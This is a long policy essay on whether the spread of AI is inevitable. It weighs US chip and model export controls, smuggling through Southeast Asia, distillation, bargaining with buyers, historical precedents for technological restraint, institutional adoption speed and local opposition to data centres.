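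Barnett and colleagues first point out that inventors often make the same discovery at the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the modern way to smelt aluminium in 1886. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues conclude that once the necessary conditions exist, invention soon follows. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4 itself.

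Dafoe similarly told 80,000 Hours that a breakthrough tends to come within a certain window of time, whoever makes it. Researchers, he said, had some of the main ideas behind neural networks long before compute was cheap enough to make them useful. If the ideas had come late, compute would have been so cheap by then that any doctoral student could have stumbled on them.

These cases suggest that stopping one inventor seldom stops an invention, though it may change who benefits. Bell's application was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's was the thirty-ninth, and Bell got the patent. The evidence is also biased, because a list of inventions that several people made cannot include possible technologies that nobody developed. A few people with modest means could build a telephone, whereas a frontier model needs huge numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can supply.

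Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that developed many of the same things separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army, much like the Spanish. But the Spanish also had steel, guns and ocean-going ships, which helped them conquer the Aztecs. So even if all societies are heading for the same technologies, it can matter a great deal who gets them first.

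The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea more exactly in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), as the technological completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development does not "effectively cease". He reasons that a neglected technology gets easier to develop as general knowledge and instruments improve, until even a tiny effort will succeed.

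Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or people might never develop a technology that they could have, even though science as a whole continued. A lasting worldwide ban on the most advanced AI would be an example of the second.

A government that accepts the conjecture still has most of its AI policy to decide, because the conjecture concerns only whether someone will build the most advanced systems. It sets no date, so it is compatible with a century's delay. Bostrom adds that people who obtain a capability may use it in various ways or never use it, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and the laws in force at the time.

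### Copies that nobody can recall

Failed bans are a more immediate reason to think that governments cannot stop the spread of AI. In the early nineteenth century Britain made it illegal to export industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad and other countries industrialised. In the 1990s the American government classified strong encryption software as a munition, prosecuted developers and promoted the Clipper Chip, which had a back door for the authorities. According to Barnett and colleagues, these efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. They attribute apparent successes, such as limits on nuclear power and human cloning, to good substitutes or slow rewards.

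Open-weight models spread in the same way. A government can punish developers for publishing weights or order websites to remove the files, but copies will survive. People who have a model can keep using it whatever happens later, so the best open-weight model released so far sets a minimum level of capability that will remain available, and each better release raises it.

Published weights are the firmest support for the claim that AI will remain in wide use, but the argument has limits. The largest models need expensive chips, whose sale governments can control, whereas encryption software runs on any home computer. Copies also do not improve on their own, so a ban on new releases would leave users with increasingly outdated models. Developers could still choose not to build the next frontier model, or not to release it.

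### Pace and form

Even Barnett and colleagues do not think the pace of progress is fixed. They write that it may be possible to delay a technology or regulate its use, though not to give it up entirely, and they urge readers to help speed up automation. But a delay may be enough for supporters of export controls, since they value even a short lead.

The three are much bolder about the form AI will take, arguing that AI that replaces workers will win out over AI that assists them. Someone with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They expect the same logic to apply to virtually every job. The argument works if customers want only the cheapest clean room and the law lets them buy it, but it is weaker where people value a human teacher or judge, or where a legislature requires one.

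The Cosmos Institute replied that people have steered powerful technologies before and can do so again. It called for powerful AI that keeps a central place for humans, which it described as the AI equivalent of renewable energy. The researcher Jan Kulveit objected that Barnett and colleagues ignore the possibility that humanity could get better at acting together. Kulveit concedes that humanity is not very coordinated now but thinks the trend is towards more deliberate action. Neither reply shows that coordination is likely, but they do show that the argument that AI's course is fixed depends on a prediction about politics as well as on facts about technology.

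### Why promote something inevitable?

The United States would not need an export campaign if its dominance in AI were inevitable, and David Sacks did not think it was. The Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* (2025) reports that Sacks, at an event in Pittsburgh in July 2025, predicted that either the United States or China would dominate AI within five years. He said a Huawei victory would mean that "we did something very, very wrong," which implies that Americans could prevent one.

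Sacks made the point again at Davos in January 2026, while he still held his White House post. *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) quotes him as worrying that "we could lose the AI race" if the states passed 1,200 different AI laws. He noted that 83 percent of people surveyed in China saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, against 39 percent in the United States. He also feared a "fit of pessimism", and Bove cites Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centres as an example. These fears make sense only if laws and public opinion can slow AI down, at least within one country.

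Sacks's statements are consistent if he believes only that some country's AI will spread around the world and that policy can decide whose. This gives Washington a reason to promote exports, since refusing to sell would leave the market to China. It does not mean that the United States gains from every sale or should hurry countries that would otherwise adopt AI slowly.

The weaker claim also depends on China being able to replace America as a supplier, and its ability to do so varies by layer of the AI stack. If Washington withholds an American model, users abroad can download a Chinese one the same day. But a country that cannot buy Nvidia's chips depends on Huawei making enough to spare.

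## The case for restricting or bargaining over American AI exports

*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it could not make enough for customers in China. A country that Washington refuses to supply therefore cannot simply buy its chips from China, at least for now. A strategy of control depends on this lack of an alternative, and so does a strategy of leverage, since a buyer with a good alternative has little reason to make concessions.

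### What exports could cost

As long as chipmakers can sell everything they produce, a chip that goes abroad is one that no American company can use. The Commerce Department accepted this reasoning in January 2026, when it changed its policy on sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, but it requires exporters to show that production for China will not take factory capacity from American customers. Exporters may also ship China no more than half of what they sell for use in the United States.

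IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculated that sales at that cap would still raise China's total processing power to more than three and a half times its projected 2026 level. Actual sales also depend on the Chinese government, which has discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

Exports to friendlier countries carry a different risk, that the host government might seize the infrastructure. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose June 2024 memo is the best-known argument for control, asked whether America wanted the infrastructure for the next Manhattan Project in the hands of "some capricious Middle Eastern dictatorship". Winter-Levy lists precedents that would become relevant if AI grew as important as Aschenbrenner expects, including Iran's nationalisation of British oil interests in the 1950s and Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956.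 A seized data centre would probably lose value faster than a seized oilfield, because the former owner could cut off repairs and software updates, but stolen model weights would keep working.

Supporters of control also point out that Washington can later reverse a decision to withhold chips but cannot take back chips already sold. Supporters of diffusion reply that a lost market may be just as hard to recover, as in Arthur's model of lock-in. Which loss is worse depends largely on how quickly AI changes the balance of power.

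### Electricity or the atomic bomb

Winter-Levy finds that people who favour diffusion tend to see AI as more like electricity than the atomic bomb. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe have argued that general-purpose technologies affect national power after long delays, by making many industries more productive. If AI follows this pattern, having the best model a year early is worth little, and a country that gives up foreign customers to protect such a lead loses more than it gains.

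People who favour control often expect breakthroughs that give a sudden advantage to the first country to make them. The atomic bomb is an imperfect example, because the United States was the only country to have it for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and still did not gain lasting dominance.

A better reason to expect an abrupt change is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes it as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies use their models to write code and run chips more efficiently, as they have long done. At the other end, models would build their successors without human help, which Rhodium thinks is not yet possible but may be near.

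If better AI speeds up research, a six-month lead can become a much larger advantage in capability. Suppose one country is six months ahead of another. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. Now suppose that better AI speeds up research so much that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Each country's capability would then grow without limit as it neared a certain date, and the follower's date would come six months after the leader's. A year before its own date, the leader would be 1.5 times as capable as the follower. A month before, it would be seven times as capable.

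No real technology can grow like this for long, since it would run short of chips, electricity or useful ideas. The calculation also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. If copying cut the lag to one month, the leader would be only twice as capable as the follower a month before the leader's date.

Anthropic and many advocates of controls think the United States has limited time to use its compute advantage before such an acceleration. Anthropic's position is also tied to Dario Amodei's proposal to pace frontier development, which America could accept only if China slowed down too. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, by contrast, sees recursive self-improvement as another normal step in AI development. Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, since Anthropic competes with Chinese models and Nvidia wants to sell chips in China.

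### Three questions and eight futures

Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who has built AI systems for the government, proposed a way to compare these positions in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ask three questions. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or will it level off for a long time and remain uneven? Will breakthroughs be hard or easy to copy? Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or is it concentrating on using and selling what others invent? Two answers to each question give eight possible futures:

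| | AI progress | Catching up | China | What they recommend on exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten controls as far as Washington can enforce them |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the most advanced AI; give selected partners secure access |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Use chip controls to buy time, unless China has good chips of its own |
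| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Spread safe American systems before China sells cheap copies |
| 5 | Levels off | Hard | Racing | Export quickly, but keep controls that slow China |
| 6 | Levels off | Hard | Not racing | Welcome partners, but keep critical parts at home |
| 7 | Levels off | Easy | Racing | Make exports central to foreign policy; controls may backfire |
| 8 | Levels off | Easy | Not racing | Compete to make American systems the world's default |

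In Winter-Levy's terms, control makes most sense in the first future and diffusion in the last two. Leverage best suits the second and sixth futures, because the United States would have a secure lead and time to choose its partners and set conditions.

Sullivan and Feldman argue that the value of export controls depends at least as much on whether catching up in AI is hard as on whether superintelligence is near, which is often the focus of debates about exports. Controls are useful if catching up is hard, even when AI progress levels off, but lose much of their value if it is easy, even when superintelligence is possible. Washington can itself make catching up harder by withholding chips.

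Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose which of eight futures they think is most likely, test each policy against it, and then check how much harm the policy would do in the other seven and whether they could reverse it. Sullivan has a stake in the subject because he served in the White House when the Biden administration wrote the AI Diffusion Rule. But he and Feldman also identify futures in which such a rule would do more harm than good.

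### How far behind is China?

The evidence on chips suggests that catching up is hard. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to estimate that the site has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The paper projects that Horinger will remain far behind until at least 2028. China has abundant energy for data centres, but American export controls have left Huawei with slower and less efficient chips than Nvidia's.

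Production figures also show a wide gap, and unlike a comparison of two sites, they don't depend on how widely China spreads its chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Nvidia's total compute output at roughly 25 times Huawei's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives the same ratio for 2026, even on generous assumptions about Huawei, and projects that it will reach 50 to one in 2027. David Feith, in an analysis published by the Hudson Institute, cites estimates for 2026 that imply a ratio between 43 and 111 to one.

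Chinese AI companies have much more compute than these figures suggest, because they also use American chips. They buy some legally, get some through smugglers, and rent some in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, put China's compute from foreign clouds in 2026 at the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips. Before Washington changed its rules in November, the forecast for the end of 2027 was 2.8 million.

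### Copying models and withdrawing them

Models are easier to copy than chips. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, which gives it some of the benefit of the stronger model's training at much lower cost. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

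Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In talks with the United States that July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

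If the American official is right, Chinese developers owe much of their progress to American models and might fall further behind without them. But chip controls alone would not set them back in this way, because distillation requires only access to a model's answers. Distillation also weakens the usual assurance that a developer can sell access to a closed model without giving the model away. A rival that distils a model may get a cheaper one that is good enough for many customers, even without the original's weights.

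The government can also block all foreign access to a model. The Commerce Department did this for almost three weeks in June 2026 by applying export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind Pax Silica, said the curbs were meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026). If a model were good at finding flaws in software, a delay of a few weeks could give the operators of power grids and banks time to repair their systems before attackers could use the model.

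OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order that June had called for a "voluntary framework" that would let the government examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

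The withdrawal of Anthropic's models is good evidence that Washington can quickly stop an American company from selling a closed model abroad, but not that it can stop foreign customers from switching to a Chinese one.

### Chips that reach China through Southeast Asia

Export controls achieve little if the chips reach China anyway. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, looked for diverted chips in public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Taiwan records where it ships goods and China records where they were made, so a Taiwanese server that goes to China through Malaysia appears as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures.

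The discrepancy alone does not prove smuggling, because the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues therefore looked at prices. Servers that passed through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and they think prices that high are possible only if many of the servers contained AI chips. From these prices and private data, they conclude that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Horinger, by comparison, can supply at most 286 megawatts to its AI equipment. Nanos and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, a company that sells such data, and outsiders cannot check the private data behind their estimate. But the trade figures are public, and they are hard to explain without large-scale diversion.

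The November 2026 rule on remote access responded to both smuggling and renting. Commerce issued it, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil. It also applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States that rent "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Suppliers to these data centres need a licence if they know the chips are for such rentals. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain one.

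The threshold is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold, far too few to train a frontier model. Operators must add up the compute in data centres they link together, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a large cluster into small ones. The rule does not cover the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

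Nanos and colleagues point out two gaps in the rule. Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, and many of the chips that reach China appear to be re-exported from the United States. Even so, the rule had effects within weeks. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks suspended loans for related projects. Commerce also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, and six other companies in the region.

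Washington and American AI companies moved in the same month against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could now fall up to nine months behind their competitors. That delay would hardly matter if AI's effects take decades to appear.

### Two scenarios to 2030

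Rhodium Group estimated how the next American decisions would affect the gap between all the AI compute in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

In its first scenario, Trump makes deals with China. Chinese companies may rent American chips, but only through large American cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the controls on smuggling and remote access strictly and withdraw the licences for H200 sales. The results for 2030 depend on how quickly China expands its own chip production:

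| | American compute as a multiple of Chinese compute, 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement gives the United States a bigger advantage in every column. By 2030, though, Chinese production matters about as much as American policy. Under strict enforcement, rapid growth in Chinese production would cut the American advantage from 17 times to 5 times.

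Rhodium thinks Washington will most likely hesitate between the two scenarios, because officials fear Chinese retaliation and because technology executives' influence in the White House rises and falls. China would meanwhile continue to pursue self-reliance.

### Do controls make China self-reliant?

Critics of export controls usually reply that the controls give China a reason to build what it can no longer buy. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the controls of October 2022 gained time but also pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips and to get more out of less hardware. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, covers a report that reached a similar conclusion about Chinese supply chains. Huang adds that China will stay dependent on American compute only if it has access to it.

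In its strongest form, this argument is that strict enforcement would guarantee rapid growth in Chinese production and that deals would prevent it. Even if that were true, Rhodium's figures imply that the United States would have five times as much compute as China in 2030 under either policy, and a larger lead in 2027 under strict enforcement.

The policies would differ in their later effects. China would be open to American pressure if it rented its compute from American cloud companies, but not if it had a large chip industry, which would also let it export chips to other countries. People who expect AI to matter most after 2030 have much more reason to take the self-reliance argument seriously than people who expect the decisive years to come sooner.

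Controls are also probably not the main cause of China's effort. Beijing made self-reliance in chips a goal well before 2022, and it told companies to avoid Nvidia's products even when Washington was willing to sell them. Banning sales of finished chips gives Huawei more customers, but banning sales of chipmaking machines limits how many chips it can produce. Somala and Bye conclude that export controls restrict Huawei's most important means of growth and that the company is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

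Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, so Washington should combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in domestic research.

### Bargaining over access

Supporters of bargaining accept that the American advantage in chips is temporary and want to use it while it lasts. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI proposed that Washington ask only for measures that reduce catastrophic risks, and only from the largest buyers of compute. Buyers could more easily see these demands as reasonable because they would be few and concern AI itself.

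How much a buyer will concede depends on what it can get elsewhere. Because Huawei cannot supply foreign customers, a government that wants a large cluster of advanced chips has few alternatives to American chips. The United States can therefore ask for more now than it probably could in 2030. Qatar, for example, recently accepted a deal in which American companies are to operate most of the data centres.

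Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) doubts that governments will readily trade their sovereignty for technology that Washington controls. Saudi Arabia responded to earlier limits on its chip purchases by expanding joint ventures with Chinese companies, and invested $400 million in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu. One industry source told Winter-Levy that country-by-country limits would act as a "trustometer", showing every government how much Washington trusted it compared with its neighbours. According to Emirati sources, Chinese officials also used the long wait for American licences as proof that the United States was an unreliable partner. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models gave buyers another reason to doubt American promises, because foreign customers lost access without breaking any agreement.

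### Four historical comparisons

Opponents of controls often cite Britain's bans on exporting textile machinery, which they say mainly shrank the market for British machine makers and helped other countries overtake them. Yet Britain remained the leading industrial power for decades while the bans were in force, so it is hard to show that the bans did the country much harm. The bans failed to contain the technology because a skilled worker could carry it abroad. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, emigrated in 1789 and built similar machines in Rhode Island from memory. The spread of algorithms resembles this much more than the spread of advanced chips does, because chips require factories and equipment that only a few companies can build.

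American satellite controls are a closer parallel. In 1998 Congress voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons. European manufacturers then advertised satellites without American parts, and Congress relaxed the law more than a decade later. Winter-Levy says only that the controls "may have" fuelled the growth of foreign competitors, since other governments had their own reasons to support space industries. The case suggests that controls backfire when customers can turn to another capable supplier. Customers can already do this for AI models, and they will be able to do it for AI chips when Huawei has enough to export.

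Advocates of restriction can point to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Dwight Eisenhower announced in 1953. The United States shared civilian nuclear technology to extend its influence, but this also sped up the spread of facilities that could produce fuel for a bomb, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water.

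But most of the countries that acquired nuclear technology never built a bomb. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country physically able to build one had so far resisted the temptation. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Recipients also had to promise peaceful use and, increasingly, to accept inspections, so the programme is some evidence that exports can give the supplier leverage, as well as a warning about sharing technology. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the comparison because AI is a general-purpose technology. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium, but the same AI chips can be used in a hospital or a weapons laboratory.

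The "internet freedom" policy is the most relevant precedent for the hope that American values will spread with American products. From the 1990s, American governments urged other countries to leave the internet largely unregulated and uncensored, expecting openness to favour both American companies and democracy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The De-Americanization of Internet Freedom* discusses the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith's account of why the policy failed: other governments rejected American ideas about privacy and free speech, Edward Snowden's leaks exposed the American government's own surveillance, and Russia exploited the open American internet to interfere in the 2016 election. American internet companies still won enormous markets abroad. Supporters of AI exports therefore have good reason to expect revenue, but much less reason to expect foreign customers to adopt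 American values.

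## The case that adopting AI is a choice

Both sides of the argument over exports tend to assume that other countries want as much AI as they can get. Other critics think governments, companies and voters can still decide whether to adopt AI, for what purposes and how fast. Some object to calling the spread of AI inevitable, some point out that few companies can build the most advanced systems, and some stress that institutions change slowly. A reader can accept any one of these arguments and reject the others.

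### Who gains from talk of inevitability

In the scenario *Europe 2031*, a group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors describe a Europe that fails to secure its own access to frontier AI. By 2031 it can only become an American protectorate, turn to China or fade into irrelevance. To prevent this, they recommend building data centres on a huge scale with American cloud companies, in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. In *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, the technology policy researcher Frederike Kaltheuner writes that this would require Europe to go from about 2 gigawatts of AI capacity to 55 in five years, and that the data centres would use more electricity than all of Germany did in 2024.

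Kaltheuner calls the reasoning behind this a "politics of inevitability". The plan makes sense only if AI spreads through whole economies within years, the best models hold a lasting lead, and that lead is worth more to European users than American companies charge for it. She regards each of these as a bet. In the scenario, Washington and Beijing also ban open-weight models, which removes Europe's cheapest way of avoiding dependence. Once readers accept that the future is settled, looser labour protections and fast-tracked permits look necessary, and few people ask who benefits, though the American cloud companies plainly would.

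Her main complaint is that the scenario dramatises the harm from ignoring a true forecast and leaves out the cost of acting on a false one. Someone who ignores that cost will favour the construction programme however unlikely the scenario is. Suppose the programme costs *C*, the scenario has probability *p*, and Europe would lose *L* if the scenario came true and the programme had not been built. If the programme were certain to work, it would be worth building when *pL* is greater than *C*. With *C* at a quarter of *L*, Europe should build if it thinks the scenario more than 25 percent likely. If the programme had only an even chance of working, that threshold would rise to 50 percent.

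A claim can serve the people who make it and still be true, and Kaltheuner accepts that the *Europe 2031* scenario may turn out to be right. *Europe 2031* treats the path of the technology as fixed but Europe's response as open, and it is partly about "what can still be done to change course." Kaltheuner replies that governments shape the technology's market too, for example when they decide whether public offices must buy software that lets them switch AI suppliers.

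Schoemaker, who directs a digital governance laboratory in Geneva, extends the argument to poorer countries. American and Chinese officials each offer these countries a package of technology and rules, and the countries may conclude that they can only choose which power to depend on. Schoemaker would rather they pooled their money and compute, as African governments began to do when they set up an Africa AI Council in November 2025. The council builds on a $60 billion fund that Schoemaker concedes is "far more announced than disbursed", so this alternative hardly exists yet.

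### Few companies and few suppliers

In *On Inevitability*, the programmer Fernando Borretti (2026) writes about superintelligence rather than the everyday use of AI. He argues that calling something inevitable gives nobody a reason to do it today, because almost anything will happen over a long enough future, including human extinction. He proposes adding a number of years to the claim, so that superintelligence would be "10-inevitable" if it were bound to arrive within ten years. He denies that it is. This is a good answer to anyone who uses Bostrom's technological completion conjecture to justify building superintelligence quickly, because the conjecture sets no date.

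Borretti points to how concentrated the industry is. By his count, only two companies are at the frontier, both in the same city. They spend hundreds of billions of dollars to push it slightly forward, and so few researchers can do this that they keep moving between the same employers. He thinks the spread of nuclear weapons once looked much harder to stop than the spread of AI does now, since Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted them and even North Korea built one.

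The frontier includes more than two companies. Kaltheuner describes it as a few American developers with several Chinese ones level with them or just behind, so closing the top two would mostly pass the lead to someone else. The chip supply supports Borretti's argument better than his own examples do. Schoemaker notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. Huawei manages without extreme ultraviolet machines, but with the losses in speed and volume described above. A handful of governments acting together could therefore make frontier training very difficult.

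The United States and China would first have to want a ban. Borretti expects China to cooperate because neither country gains from destroying itself. That reasoning holds only if both governments believe superintelligence would be a catastrophe, and even then each might build it out of fear that the other would, as in the adoption game above. He also says AI companies have little political power to resist regulation, but technology executives' influence on American export policy suggests otherwise. A ban would have to get stricter over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

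### Institutions and the speed of adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for the thesis of "AI as normal technology", compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects. They still reject technological determinism. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, describe four stages between an advance in the laboratory and its effect on society:

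1. Developers make a model more capable.
2. Companies turn the model into useful products.
3. People learn to use the products and change their habits.
4. Organisations and legislatures change their structures and rules.

Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a more capable model does little to remove those at the later stages. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, hardly anyone was using them. Use rose sharply once ChatGPT began to choose the model automatically. As an example of the fourth stage, Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the harm caused by the delay.

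They conclude that AI's benefits and harms arise when someone deploys it, which gives employers, regulators and users many chances to influence the result. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) likewise criticise writers who expect AI to dissolve human institutions and leave "only pure, undiluted progress."

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that adoption is slow where safety is critical but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much AI could change human life. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, which Rhodium Group now thinks may be near. Their argument about institutions does not depend on that claim, because they expect the later stages to stay slow even if AI improves itself, since institutions would still have to change rules such as those on hospital liability.

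The argument has two other weaknesses. First, slow adoption can happen without anyone choosing it. Aviation officials never decided to keep their old equipment, and a country could likewise adopt AI slowly through neglect. Second, institutions control only part of adoption. A hospital can refuse to buy a diagnostic system, but a student can use a chatbot at home without a committee's approval.

### Technologies that governments held back

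Societies have turned down technologies before, with varying success. The incentive to go ahead was strongest for nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, nearly three times as many as have them today. Sweden pursued a bomb for two decades before it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. South Africa built six and then dismantled them. Inspectors enforced the treaty, and suppliers restricted the sale of nuclear fuel and equipment. American alliances mattered at least as much, because they protected countries such as West Germany and Japan that had no bomb of their own, and let Washington make South Korea and Taiwan end secret programmes.

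This restraint mostly held, although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it and tested a bomb in 2006. The countries that already had large arsenals kept them. This history is good evidence that governments can limit the spread of a very valuable technology, but it doesn't suggest that they could have stopped the first country from building it.

President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, and an international convention banning them took effect in 1975. The sacrifice was smaller, since germs are slow and hard to aim, and the United States could deter attacks with nuclear weapons. The convention has no inspections, so cheating is hard to detect and should be expected. The United States complied, but the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly broke it for almost two decades, running the largest biological weapons programme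 in history, with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence only in 1992.

Human germline editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants can inherit. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none explicitly allowed it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and no wave of imitators followed. The incentive to copy him was modest, though, because most couples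 at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead. In 2025 American start-ups began raising money to research embryo editing, so the restraint may weaken.

Supersonic airliners are the weakest example of choice. Congress stopped paying for Boeing's design in 1971, and two years later the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flights over land because of the noise. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, but airlines flew only 14, and the last retired in 2003. The American ban lasted until Trump ordered its repeal in June 2025. It was easy to maintain because few passengers would pay for the extra fuel needed to save a few hours.

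Barnett and colleagues argue that restraint succeeds when a technology has good substitutes or its rewards are slow to arrive. This explanation fits supersonic airliners and germline editing well, and biological weapons fairly well. It fits nuclear weapons only if an alliance with the United States counts as a substitute for a bomb. Nuclear restraint also relied on scarce materials, sites that inspectors could visit, and the United States' power to reward countries that held back and punish those that did not. Training a frontier model also takes scarce chips and large sites, but no outside power could reward and punish the United States and China in the same way. The nuclear precedent offers little help with models that anyone can download.

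### The revolt against data centres

The largest refusal of AI in 2026 was local opposition to data centres. Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, tracks this opposition in the United States. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports another 45, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter. Those 45 were over half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. Data Center Watch also found 843 opposition groups, with at least one in every state except Hawaii.

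These totals combine cancelled and delayed projects, so a project delayed by a few months counts as much as one that was cancelled. They are a better measure of how widespread the opposition is than of how much computing capacity it has prevented.

Many local governments have imposed moratoria, which are temporary bans, on new data centres. *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) reports that a University of Virginia laboratory had found more than 300 in force across 45 states by early November. The most common length is one year. The laboratory recorded 73 new moratoria in June but only 28 in September, so the rate of adoption may have peaked. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) gives a much lower figure from the National League of Cities, which knew of at least 76 local governments that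 had tried to pass a moratorium or a permanent ban, and most had succeeded.

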